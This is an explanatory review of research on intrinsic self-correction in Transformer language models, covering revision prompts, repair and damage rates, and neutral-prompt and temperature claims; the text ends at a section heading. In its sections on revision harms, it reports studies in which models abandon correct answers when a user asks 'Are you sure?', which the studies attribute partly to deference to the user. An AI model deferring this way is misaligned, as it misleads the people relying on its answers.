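# Innate self-correction in language models and the claim that it is universal among Transformers

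## What self-correction is, and what "innate" and "universal" would mean

A language model self-corrects when it recovers from an error in its own output. Some researchers use the term loosely, to include corrections made with help from search engines or code interpreters. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave the name "intrinsic self-correction" to the narrower case where the model gets no outside information about whether its answer was right.

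Researchers disagree about whether this narrower ability is innate, roughly meaning that a model has it without training aimed at it, and whether it is universal among Transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when models reviewed their own answers. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports that accuracy rose for several models when the prompts were neutral. The leading models of 2026, which their developers trained to reason at length, do correct themselves in practice, so the current dispute is about where the ability comes from and how far it extends. Much of this dispute arises because researchers test different things under the same name.

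### How a Transformer writes, and how developers train one

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A Transformer turns each token in its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position use information from the positions before it. The network then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling program picks one (at "temperature zero", always the most probable), adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. The probability of an answer y₁…yₙ to a prompt x is the product of the terms p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

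The model cannot erase anything in this loop, so it can only correct an error by writing more text. If it writes a wrong number at token 40, that number becomes part of the input for token 41 and every later token, so one error can spoil the whole solution. But the original question also stays in the input, so the network has the information it needs to detect that the number conflicts with the question.

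How the network handles the conflict depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data and saved copies of the model ("checkpoints") for every stage. In pre-training, the model learned only to predict the next token, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly web pages, code and scientific papers (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Mid-training followed, on 100 billion tokens of selected data, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation.

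Post-training turns a base model into a product. The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned one version on written-out reasoning, tuned it further on pairs of better and worse responses, and finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outcomes such as a correct final answer. The team trained another version to give short, direct replies. For a third, RL-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning to the base model without first training it on reasoning examples, a procedure known as zero-RL.

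### Four things that go by the name

Researchers have studied prompted revision longer than any other form of self-correction. The model answers, is prompted to review its answer, and then answers again. Huang and colleagues used three steps: the model answered, wrote feedback on its answer, and answered again.

In-stream correction happens within a single response, without anyone asking for it. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The problem sets overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate of $10. The researchers had another model change this to 1.5 times in the opening of Llama's solution. Llama then wrote that the multiplier in the problem was 1.2 and recomputed the overtime rate as $12.

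In implicit recovery, a model reaches the right answer after an error without mentioning the error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), cut the text off there and had the model continue. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's Gemma 2 9B silently reached the right answer in 94.5% of continuations and openly corrected the error in 1.6%. Whether the silent cases count as correction is debatable, and Jia and Mu think the model was ignoring its written steps on problems this easy. Silent recovery is also hard to distinguish from open correction in practice. Another language model labelled the continuations, and when Jia and Mu reworded its instructions, the share of successful continuations it labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, while the share of all continuations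 that ended in a wrong answer did not change.

Compensation inside the network is further from the everyday meaning of "self-correction". An experimenter disables or disturbs one component, and later layers make up for part of the damage before the network outputs a token. The text may never contain an error. A network could compensate well and still recover poorly from a wrong sentence it has already written, so evidence for compensation is not evidence for the three forms of self-correction that concern text.

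### Detecting, locating and repairing

To correct an error explicitly, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step, and produce a better one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured these abilities separately in three older models, using 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo classed 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong, but repaired only 45 when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku detected only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions, but repaired 43. So a model can repair errors that it fails to detect, presumably by solving the problem again.

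Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. A proper measure also needs the false-alarm rate. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a partial solution, one sound and one with an arithmetic error, and counts how often the model's continuation of each contains a revision marker such as "wait" within two sentences. The rate for the flawed copy is the hit rate, and the rate for the sound copy is the false-alarm rate. The sensitivity score is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. A model that writes "wait" equally often in both cases scores zero.

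Locating seems to depend on how the model lays out its reasoning. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can find their own mistakes when they write in separate, discrete thoughts. A bad guess about the location can do harm. When Li handed the models their own guesses as hints, repairs fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude. (They rose from 5 to 8 for DeepSeek's model, out of only 30 errors, so the paper's statement that hints hurt every model does not match its own numbers.)

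An experimenter can test repair separately from detection by telling the model that its answer is wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) does this on four-option questions, where a model that drops its first choice and guesses among the rest would be right a third of the time. The hint improved accuracy over unaided reflection for all five models, but the gains ranged from only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), which covers four families of open models, identifies noticing errors during reasoning as the main bottleneck, but its models solved fewer than 40% of problems even after learning where the error was. Detection is probably the larger obstacle for most models, but they also often fail to repair errors they know about.

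A model that can correct errors may still fail to correct its own, which is called the self-correction blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, describe models that reliably fix an error when the prompt attributes it to someone else but leave the identical error in their own output.

### Repair, damage and net accuracy

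A model that reviews its answers can also spoil the good ones. Let a be the fraction of answers that are right at first. Let r be the repair rate, the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and d the damage rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. After revision the model still has a(1 − d) of its original right answers and has gained (1 − a)r new ones. Subtracting the original a leaves

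change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ad.

This is bookkeeping and holds for any set of answers scored before and after. The change is positive when (1 − a)r is larger than ad, and dividing both sides by (1 − a)d gives the condition

r/d > a/(1 − a).

Liu and Meng arrive at the same threshold in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), but they call r the "error correction rate" and d the "error introduction rate."

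If a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, and revision then fixes 20% of the 200 wrong answers but breaks 6% of the 800 right ones, the model gains 40 right answers and loses 48. Accuracy drops from 80.0% to 79.2%, even though the model corrected 40 errors. The ratio r/d is about 3.3, and it would have to be above 4 for accuracy to rise.

The requirement climbs steeply with first accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the ratio needed is 3 for a model that starts at 75% and 19 for one that starts at 95%. The same two rates from the example give very different results along the way:

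| First accuracy | r/d must exceed | Change when r = 20% and d = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +7.0 points |
| 75% | 3 | +0.5 points |
| 80% | 4 | −0.8 points |
| 95% | 19 | −4.7 points |

At 95% initial accuracy, a model that changes more than about 5.3% of its right answers to wrong ones loses accuracy even if it corrects every wrong answer. Strong models therefore look worse on this kind of test than weak models that make both kinds of change at the same rates.

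*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives real examples. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 122 of 349 wrong answers and damaged 159 of 2,921 right ones. Its repair rate was about 6.4 times its damage rate, but it needed to be 8.4 times as high to break even, so accuracy fell by 1.1 points. On GSM8K, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had the same repair rate of 35% and a damage rate more than three times as high, 19.1% against 5.4%. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it started at 17.4%, with few right answers to damage.

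I think that gain is weak evidence of better reasoning, because 17.4% is far below the scores usually reported for this model on GSM8K.

A low first score of that kind often means that the scoring program could not find an answer in the text, and a second attempt then gets credit for stating one that the program can read. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, tested for this by forcing several models' finished reasoning into a readable answer format. In the cases they examined, this reformatting alone closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the effect among answers that were readable both times.

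### Three senses of "innate"

"Innate" could mean that self-correction comes from the architecture. An untrained Transformer produces noise, so the claim has to be that its design leads it to learn self-correction from almost any training data. To test this, experimenters must train networks from scratch on data they control, including data with no corrections, and ideally compare them with other designs trained on the same data. Tests on commercial models cannot settle the question because those models all learned from broadly similar human text.

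A weaker sense is that models learn self-correction from ordinary pre-training text. People write "no, wait", publish errata and argue over each other's sums in forums, and a network that learns to predict such text might also learn to correct itself. Testing this requires base models, preferably with checkpoints from during training, and knowledge of what was in the data, because a model called "base" may already have been trained on curated reasoning. Kou and colleagues found "wait" at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens in Olmo 3 7B's output after pre-training, and 4.03 times after mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues had deliberately included written-out reasoning in the mid-training data. Using the word is only a sign of the ability, but the jump shows how easily a behavior found in a base model could come from its curated data.

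The weakest sense is that the ability is latent in a post-trained model and a prompt can draw it out. Silver and colleagues interpret their results this way, as do Chen, Su and Chiang (2026), who attribute failures of self-correction to the format of chat prompts and report that explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points without any training. Evidence for latency requires fixed weights, a fair first prompt, and a correction prompt that adds no information about the answer. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) insist on the "best-possible" first answers, because a careful second prompt can easily improve on answers to a careless first one. A latent ability may have any origin, including post-training.

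*Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024), a study of moral self-correction, uses a different test, under which an innate ability should be robust and apply consistently across tasks. This conflates innateness with universality, because a model could learn self-correction from ordinary text and still be able to do it only in arithmetic.

### What a universal claim must cover

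A claim about all Transformers has to hold across developers, model sizes, tasks, reasonable prompts and kinds of error. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) finds that revision helps on most of its benchmarks, but Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns. The kind of error matters because many experiments use injected errors, planted by the experimenter, which may differ from the on-policy errors a model makes itself. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct injected errors and found that the skill transferred poorly to the models' own errors.

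"Universal" could also apply to different claims. If the claim is that revision raises accuracy, Zhang's data refute it for the prompts tested, since accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. If the claim is only that every model repairs some errors, so that r is above zero, a fall in accuracy doesn't refute it. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, made 122 repairs even though its accuracy fell. Even a repair rate of zero may result from the test procedure. In one of Zhang's runs, Olmo 3 7B repaired none of its 786 wrong answers, but the procedure kept the first answer whenever the model gave no clear verdict, which happened 432 times.

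The claim that a particular prompt brings out self-correction in every model can be refuted by a single failure. It is much weaker to claim that every model has some prompt that brings it out, and no list of failed prompts can refute that, because the next one might work. Testing a universal claim therefore requires specifying in advance both the prompts and the repair rate that would count as success.

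## Experiments in which a model is asked to review its answer

In 2023, several groups reported that language models improved their output after criticizing it. Madaan and colleagues built Self-Refine, a loop in which one model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and rewrites it. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints their results. With GPT-4, the score for reversing the sentiment of a text rose from 3.8 to 36.2, and the score for dialogue replies, measured as a share in a head-to-head comparison, rose from 25.4 to 74.6. The score for making code more efficient rose less, from 27.3 to 36.0, and gains on reasoning were modest.

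Shinn and colleagues extended the idea to repeated attempts at a task. In their method, Reflexion, the model wrote a note after a failed attempt about what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. Kim and colleagues used a similar loop and reported gains of about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues pointed out that both groups used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The loop ended as soon as the model was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

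### The same loop with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues reran these methods with and without the answer key ("oracle labels"). They used GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts and which the models had to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions, while the other models answered 200 random questions from each. Every model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for at most two rounds. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

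| Model and benchmark | First answer | With labels | Without labels, round 1 | Without labels, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
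| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonsenseQA | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

No model gained on any benchmark without the correct-answer labels. The most dramatic case is GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, where the review prompt told the model to find problems with its answer. With labels, the model received that prompt only when its answer was wrong. The benchmark offers five options, so a model that crossed out each rejected option and guessed among the rest would correct half of its errors in two rounds. GPT-3.5 corrected about 57%, so guessing could account for most of the rise in accuracy from 75.8 to 89.7. Without labels, the model received the same prompt whether its answer was right or wrong, and accuracy fell to 38.1. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong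 options in this benchmark often look somewhat relevant, so the prompt easily pushes a model toward one of them. They also tried less leading prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, again without a gain.

GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% when it revised its answers without labels, a net loss of eight questions out of 200. Reitich calculated that GPT-4, which got nine questions wrong at first, may have repaired anywhere from none to all nine while spoiling between 8 and 17 right answers. With labels it could not spoil any, so its rise to 97.5% means exactly four repairs. Revision without labels therefore lowered GPT-4's accuracy on this sample, but its repair rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

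GPT-3.5 corrected some of its answers when asked to review them. In one problem, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, at $2 each, because a quarter of guests don't show up. The model first removed the absent quarter and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. On review, it applied the reduction only once and got the correct answer, $24. But it kept its first answer on 74.7% of GSM8K problems, and when it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

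### Equal samples and an equally good first prompt

Revision takes several model calls, which could instead be used for self-consistency, where a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is selected. Huang and colleagues compared this method with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticize each other's answers. On the full GSM8K test set, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, debate reached 83.2% and self-consistency 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and self-consistency 88.2%. Debate therefore improved on a single answer, but by less than self-consistency did with the same number of responses. Huang and colleagues applied this control only to debate. Their three-step protocol had already scored no better than a single answer.

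The other control changed the first prompt. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write sentences that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt did not make clear that the model had to use all of them, whereas the feedback prompt asked it to look for missing ones. Madaan and colleagues reported that revision raised coverage of the concepts from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues added the word "ALL" and a short instruction to the first prompt, and GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% in one call. When they then applied the Self-Refine feedback, coverage dropped to 75.1%. In this task, at least, the apparent correction came from instructions that the original first prompt had not made clear.

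### Why a model might fix what it first got wrong

Huang and colleagues also asked why a model that can correct itself would not give the right answer immediately. They argue that a well-trained model's first response to a good prompt should already be optimal for that prompt and decoding method. A request for review adds text but no information about the problem, so it may only lead the model away from its best answer.

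The paper's own voting experiment is evidence against this argument. Voting raised GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 88.2% with the same weights and no new information, so a single response was often not the best the model could do. When a model samples its output, one bad token can lead to a wrong solution. Even a program that always picks the most probable next token may miss the most probable complete answer. The phrase "optimal for the decoding method" avoids this objection only by making the claim nearly true by definition.

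A second pass also adds computation. A Transformer does a limited amount of computation per token, so a model that writes a second solution does more computation on the problem and has a draft to build on. This could raise accuracy even if the model detects no errors. A longer first answer or a second sample would also add computation, which is why the equal-sample control is important.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. The clearest case is SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. A formula with 20 variables has about a million possible assignments, but checking one only requires reading through the formula once. The benchmarks in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* included SAT and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from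 the paper's counts.

| Model | SAT accuracy | Repaired / damaged | Humanity's Last Exam accuracy | Repaired / damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 50% / 6% | 9.5 → 12.5 | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 74% / 0% | 11.0 → 13.5 | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 68% / 0.5% | 13.5 → 20.0 | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 58% / 0.7% | 16.5 → 23.5 | 19% / 52% |
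| Gemini 3 Pro (SAT), 2.5 Pro (exam) | 97.0 → 100 | 100% / 0% | 34.2 → 35.4 | 16% / 27% |

Accuracy rose in every row on both benchmarks, but for different reasons. On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their errors and kept nearly all of their right answers. On the exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 77% of its right answers but still gained 2.5 points, because it had few right answers to begin with. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so a model that starts at 11% can improve by changing its answers at random.

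The SAT result is good evidence that some models can check their own work when the check is simple. The study did not compare revision with an equal number of fresh attempts, so part of the gain may come from solving the problem again. But Mistral Large solved only about a third of the formulas at first and kept 94% of those solutions after revision. Solving them again from scratch would be unlikely to preserve so many, unless those formulas were much easier than the rest. Within BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, gains also tended to be larger on tasks whose answers are easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Two other language models rated the verifiability, and the study describes this part of the analysis as indicative. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues had reached a similar view. It found no success with prompted feedback on general tasks but made an exception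 for tasks with favorable properties, such as answers that split into separately checkable parts.

Even when an answer is easy to check in principle, a language model may not carry out the check faithfully. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, found that models reviewing their own solutions to formal reasoning and planning problems often did worse than with standard prompting. A reliable external checker improved their results considerably.

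Newer models vary widely in how well they check their own answers. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated problems into a logic-programming language, revised their programs using a solver's messages, and then approved or rejected the result. The revision was therefore not intrinsic, but the final approval rested on the model's judgment. Of the outputs that Gemini 2.5 Pro approved, 5% were wrong, compared with 12% for o4-mini and 37% for DeepSeek V3. These percentages partly reflect how many wrong outputs each model had produced.

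### Finding errors and fixing them

If checking is the weak point, a model should do much better once it knows where its error is. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and correcting errors separately. Google's PaLM 2 wrote 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five simple kinds of problem, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects. Human annotators marked the first wrong step for four kinds of problem, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth. In one solution, while sorting four words, PaLM 2 dropped "hypochlorite" at step 4. The annotators had no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly with one another.

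The researchers then showed the solutions to five models, which had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with an accuracy of only 52.9%. Having the models reason about every step in turn did not solve the problem. They wrongly reported errors in correct solutions far more often than when they judged the whole solution at once, because each extra check was another chance for a false alarm.

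To test whether PaLM 2 could correct errors, Tyen and colleagues cut its solution just before the first wrong step, sampled up to eight replacements for that step until one differed from the original, and let the model continue. On the shuffled-objects problems, this corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and made 6.7% of right answers wrong. On the other four tasks, it corrected 18% to 37% of wrong answers. The researchers conclude that finding errors is the main bottleneck and that the ability to correct them is robust.

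The first conclusion is better supported than the second. PaLM 2 was never shown its error or told that it had made one. It tried again from a good starting point, with the wrong step ruled out. Restarting from a randomly chosen step repaired roughly half as many answers on four of the five tasks, so a large part of the effect came from trying again. The benefit also depends on initial accuracy, because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to damage. Using the repair and damage rates from the shuffled-objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculated that a model starting at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

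*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) later reported that models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's solution even when given the reference solution. Models can also fail to fix errors after being told what is wrong. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark in which models use software tools under many constraints, gives the model detailed feedback about its violations. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of them and OpenAI's o3 only 18.6%. Extended thinking raised the correction rate for some models and lowered it for others, which *CCTU* attributes to models persisting with a wrong approach.

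Li measured separately how well models detect, locate and repair their errors, and proposed that stronger models are worse at repairing their own. In that study, GPT-3.5 solved 66% of the GSM8K problems and repaired 27% of its errors, while DeepSeek's model solved 94% and repaired 17%. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of those by DeepSeek's model, which more often made mistakes in the logic or in setting up the problem.

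The evidence that more accurate models repair a smaller share of their errors is thin. DeepSeek's 17% is 5 repairs out of 30, and its confidence interval of 6% to 35% includes GPT-3.5's rate. The models also classified their own errors, so the labels may be unreliable. A simpler explanation would produce the same pattern. All the models faced the same 500 problems, so the few that DeepSeek missed are probably harder than most of the 168 that GPT-3.5 missed. In the SAT results, by contrast, models that started out more accurate had higher repair rates. A strong model's repair rate probably depends on which problems it still gets wrong.

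Li also let the models reflect for up to three rounds. GPT-3.5 then repaired 114 of its 168 errors, up from 45, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 90 of 148, up from 43. DeepSeek repaired 6, up from 5. All these trials began with wrong solutions, so the totals don't count correct answers that three rounds of reflection might have made wrong.

### Why revision overturns right answers

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) focused on the harm self-correction can do. They tested nine models on the 3,270 yes/no questions of BoolQ, and three OpenAI models on programming problems, HotpotQA questions and household tasks in a text-based simulation. For the more complex tasks, they adapted earlier prompts by removing outside information, such as a statement that the model's attempt had failed.

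On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the follow-up "Are you sure? Think and answer again." lowered accuracy for all nine models. Llama 3.1 8B changed 58.8% of its right answers to wrong ones, GPT-3.5 changed 34.0%, and GPT-4o changed 11.3%. When the exchange continued for ten rounds, GPT-3.5 switched between yes and no more than six times on 81.3% of the questions.

The researchers looked for the cause in two ways. In open models, they decoded the answer the model favored at each layer. In Llama 3 8B, the pattern after "Are you sure?" closely resembled the pattern after "You are wrong," which suggests that the model processes the question much like a denial. For models without public weights, they removed pieces of the input and measured how the probability of the final answer changed. When a model abandoned a correct answer, the follow-up prompt tended to influence the new answer most. When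 the model kept its answer, the original question mattered more.

Repeating the question after the follow-up reduced the loss of accuracy, as would be expected if the follow-up draws attention away from the question. GPT-4o's loss shrank from 4.9 points to 0.5, but Llama 3.1 8B's shrank only from 20.4 to 17.2, so lost attention cannot be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on ten examples, and Llama on four, in which the model keeps a right answer after a challenge. Afterwards, none of the three changed any right answers on BoolQ, and revision raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.1 points. The training also carried over to programming, where GPT-4o's score after revision rose from 72.6% to 82.6%.

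Ten examples cannot teach a model much about the world, so the drop in accuracy on BoolQ came mostly from a habit of changing answers when questioned. A drop in accuracy after review is therefore weaker evidence that a model cannot judge its work. But the result doesn't show that the models had an innate ability to correct themselves, because they needed training to stop changing right answers to wrong ones.

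For the complex tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe three failure patterns that they compare to human biases. The models deliberated without acting, lost track of instructions in long prompts, or tried to improve on a plan that already worked. One model, for example, had carried two pillows to a sofa one at a time. On the second attempt it tried to pick up both at once, which the simulation did not allow. The statistics behind the first pattern are harder to interpret. o1-mini wrote about three times as many "think" steps in failed attempts as in normal ones, but an agent that fails to finish a task keeps going for longer anyway.

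Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested newer models with similar challenges on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 fell from 133 right answers to 67, correcting 6 errors but changing 72 right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 169 to 174, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 131 to 132. After "You are wrong!", Claude fell the most, to 49, while GPT-5.2 fell to 114 and Gemini only to 166. Neither challenge contains any information about the problem, so the large effect of the wording suggests that the falls do not measure an inability to detect errors. Saadat and Nemzer attribute the falls to conversational habits, including deference to the user, that models may pick up in post-training.

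### Models trained to reason

A model trained to reason at length may have checked its work before it answers, which leaves less for a later review to fix. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* shows this with Gemini 3 Pro on the open-ended BBEH tasks, where review raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%. The model corrected wrong answers on 1.8% of the questions and made correct answers wrong on 0.4%. The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 5.2 points, but it also made correct answers wrong on 9.6% of all questions.

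Reviewing their answers has also made some reasoning models less accurate. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.6 points on BoolQ and o1-preview lost 4.9, about the same as GPT-4o. In the household simulation, o1-mini overturned 92.3% of its successes, though this was 12 of only 13 tasks. On HotpotQA, o1-mini's accuracy did not change.

In the 2026 comparison of 29 open-weight models, Zhang found that the effect of revision depended heavily on the task. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Several reasoning models did well on Corr2Cause. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs corrected 301 wrong answers and spoiled 50 right ones, while Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 213 and spoiled 49. On GSM8K,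 Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but about half of its first solutions were cut off at a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, so that test is weak evidence of the model's ability to review a completed solution.

Forcing a model to reconsider can also have opposite effects on different models. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on a subset of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, forced reconsideration raised accuracy by 6.0 points for Qwen2.5 7B and lowered it by 4.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

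In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised faulty programs up to ten times in response to feedback. More than half of the total improvement came on the first revision. A faulty program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. Most repairs therefore came on tasks the model could sometimes solve without revision, so sampling again might also have worked. In about 38% of the cases that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program in all ten attempts, and this rose to 49% when the model could see its full history of revisions.

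## The claim that neutral prompts reveal universal self-correction

Even a mild question like "Are you sure?" makes many models give up right answers, which might hide an ability to correct themselves. Dancheng Liu and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that earlier attempts at self-correction failed because the prompts hinted at an error and the sampling was random. They conclude that language models have "universal" self-correction abilities when prompts are neutral and the temperature is zero.

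They compared three sets of review prompts. The critical set, from Huang and colleagues, tells the model to find problems with its answer and then improve it. The balanced set asks whether the answer is correct and, if not, where the logic goes wrong. The neutral set avoids words like "correct" and "problem". It asks the model to verify whether its response gives the most appropriate answer, and then to answer the original question again.

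On a CommonsenseQA question about where you can find a snake in tall grass, the model chose "field" from five options. After the critical prompt to find problems, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest". After the neutral prompt, it kept "field".

### A review in three stages

The paper divides a review into three stages. The model first writes its reasoning R₁ and an answer A. It then writes a verdict D on that answer, with reasons R₂. Finally it gives a new answer A′. The probability of the whole exchange is

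p(R₁, A) × p(D, R₂ | R₁, A) × p(A′ | D, R₂, R₁, A),

where each term also depends on the prompts up to that point.

This equation is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any model that writes one token after another, even an untrained one, so it cannot show that A′ is right more often than A. The paper gets from the equation to its claim by analogy with chain of thought, which helps a model by adding relevant text to its context before it answers. A review also adds such text.

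The analogy predicts that, in the second stage, the model's reasons can influence its verdict only if it writes them first. Dancheng Liu and colleagues tested both orders with GPT-3.5 on the 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions, with and without reasoning before the first answer.

| First answer | Review | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Net change in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | Verdict first | 75.92 | 76.00 | +1 |
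| With reasoning | Reasons first | 75.92 | 76.49 | +7 |
| Without reasoning | Verdict first | 75.35 | 74.77 | −7 |
| Without reasoning | Reasons first | 75.35 | 75.92 | +7 |

The results go in the predicted direction, but no difference exceeds seven questions, and the prompt asking for reasons first changed the order in only some responses. The last row also fits the claim poorly. The review brought accuracy to 75.92%, the same accuracy GPT-3.5 reached without review when it reasoned before its first answer, so the review here only supplied the reasoning that the first prompt had left out.

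### Why temperature might matter

The second argument concerns randomness. Suppose that a model sampling at temperature 1 would approve its answer with probability α. At temperature T, it approves with probability

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T)).

If α is 0.8, the model gives the less likely verdict 20% of the time at temperature 1, about 6% at 0.5, and never at zero. The paper treats these minority verdicts as mistakes caused by sampling, so a lower temperature should make the review more reliable.

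That follows only if the model's most likely verdict is usually right. When that verdict is to approve a wrong answer, a temperature of zero guarantees that the model misses the error, while sampling would give it some chance of catching it. The argument therefore assumes that the model can mostly tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which is a large part of what the paper set out to show.

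GPT-3.5 behaved as predicted. The researchers kept its first answers on CommonsenseQA fixed and raised only the temperature of the neutral review. The review changed accuracy by +0.1 points at temperature zero, −2.4 at 1.0, and −3.5 at 1.5. GPT-4 Turbo, tested on 200 questions, gained 3.5 points at both zero and 1.0, and 4.5 at 1.2. The paper attributes the difference to whether the verdict or the reasons came first. GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict first, when the verdict was still uncertain, while GPT-4 Turbo tended to reason first, so the reasons nearly determined its verdict.

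GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 3.5 points probably reflects its low first score more than the effect of review. Its first answers scored 81.0% at temperature zero, but between 84.5% and 86.5% at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Review raised the low score to 84.5% and changed the higher ones by at most half a point. On all 1,221 questions at temperature zero, the first answers scored 84.1% and review added only half a point.

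The prompt's wording mattered much more than the temperature. With the critical prompt, GPT-3.5 lost 7.6 points at temperature 0 and 8.8 at temperature 1.

### Do critical prompts flip answers at random?

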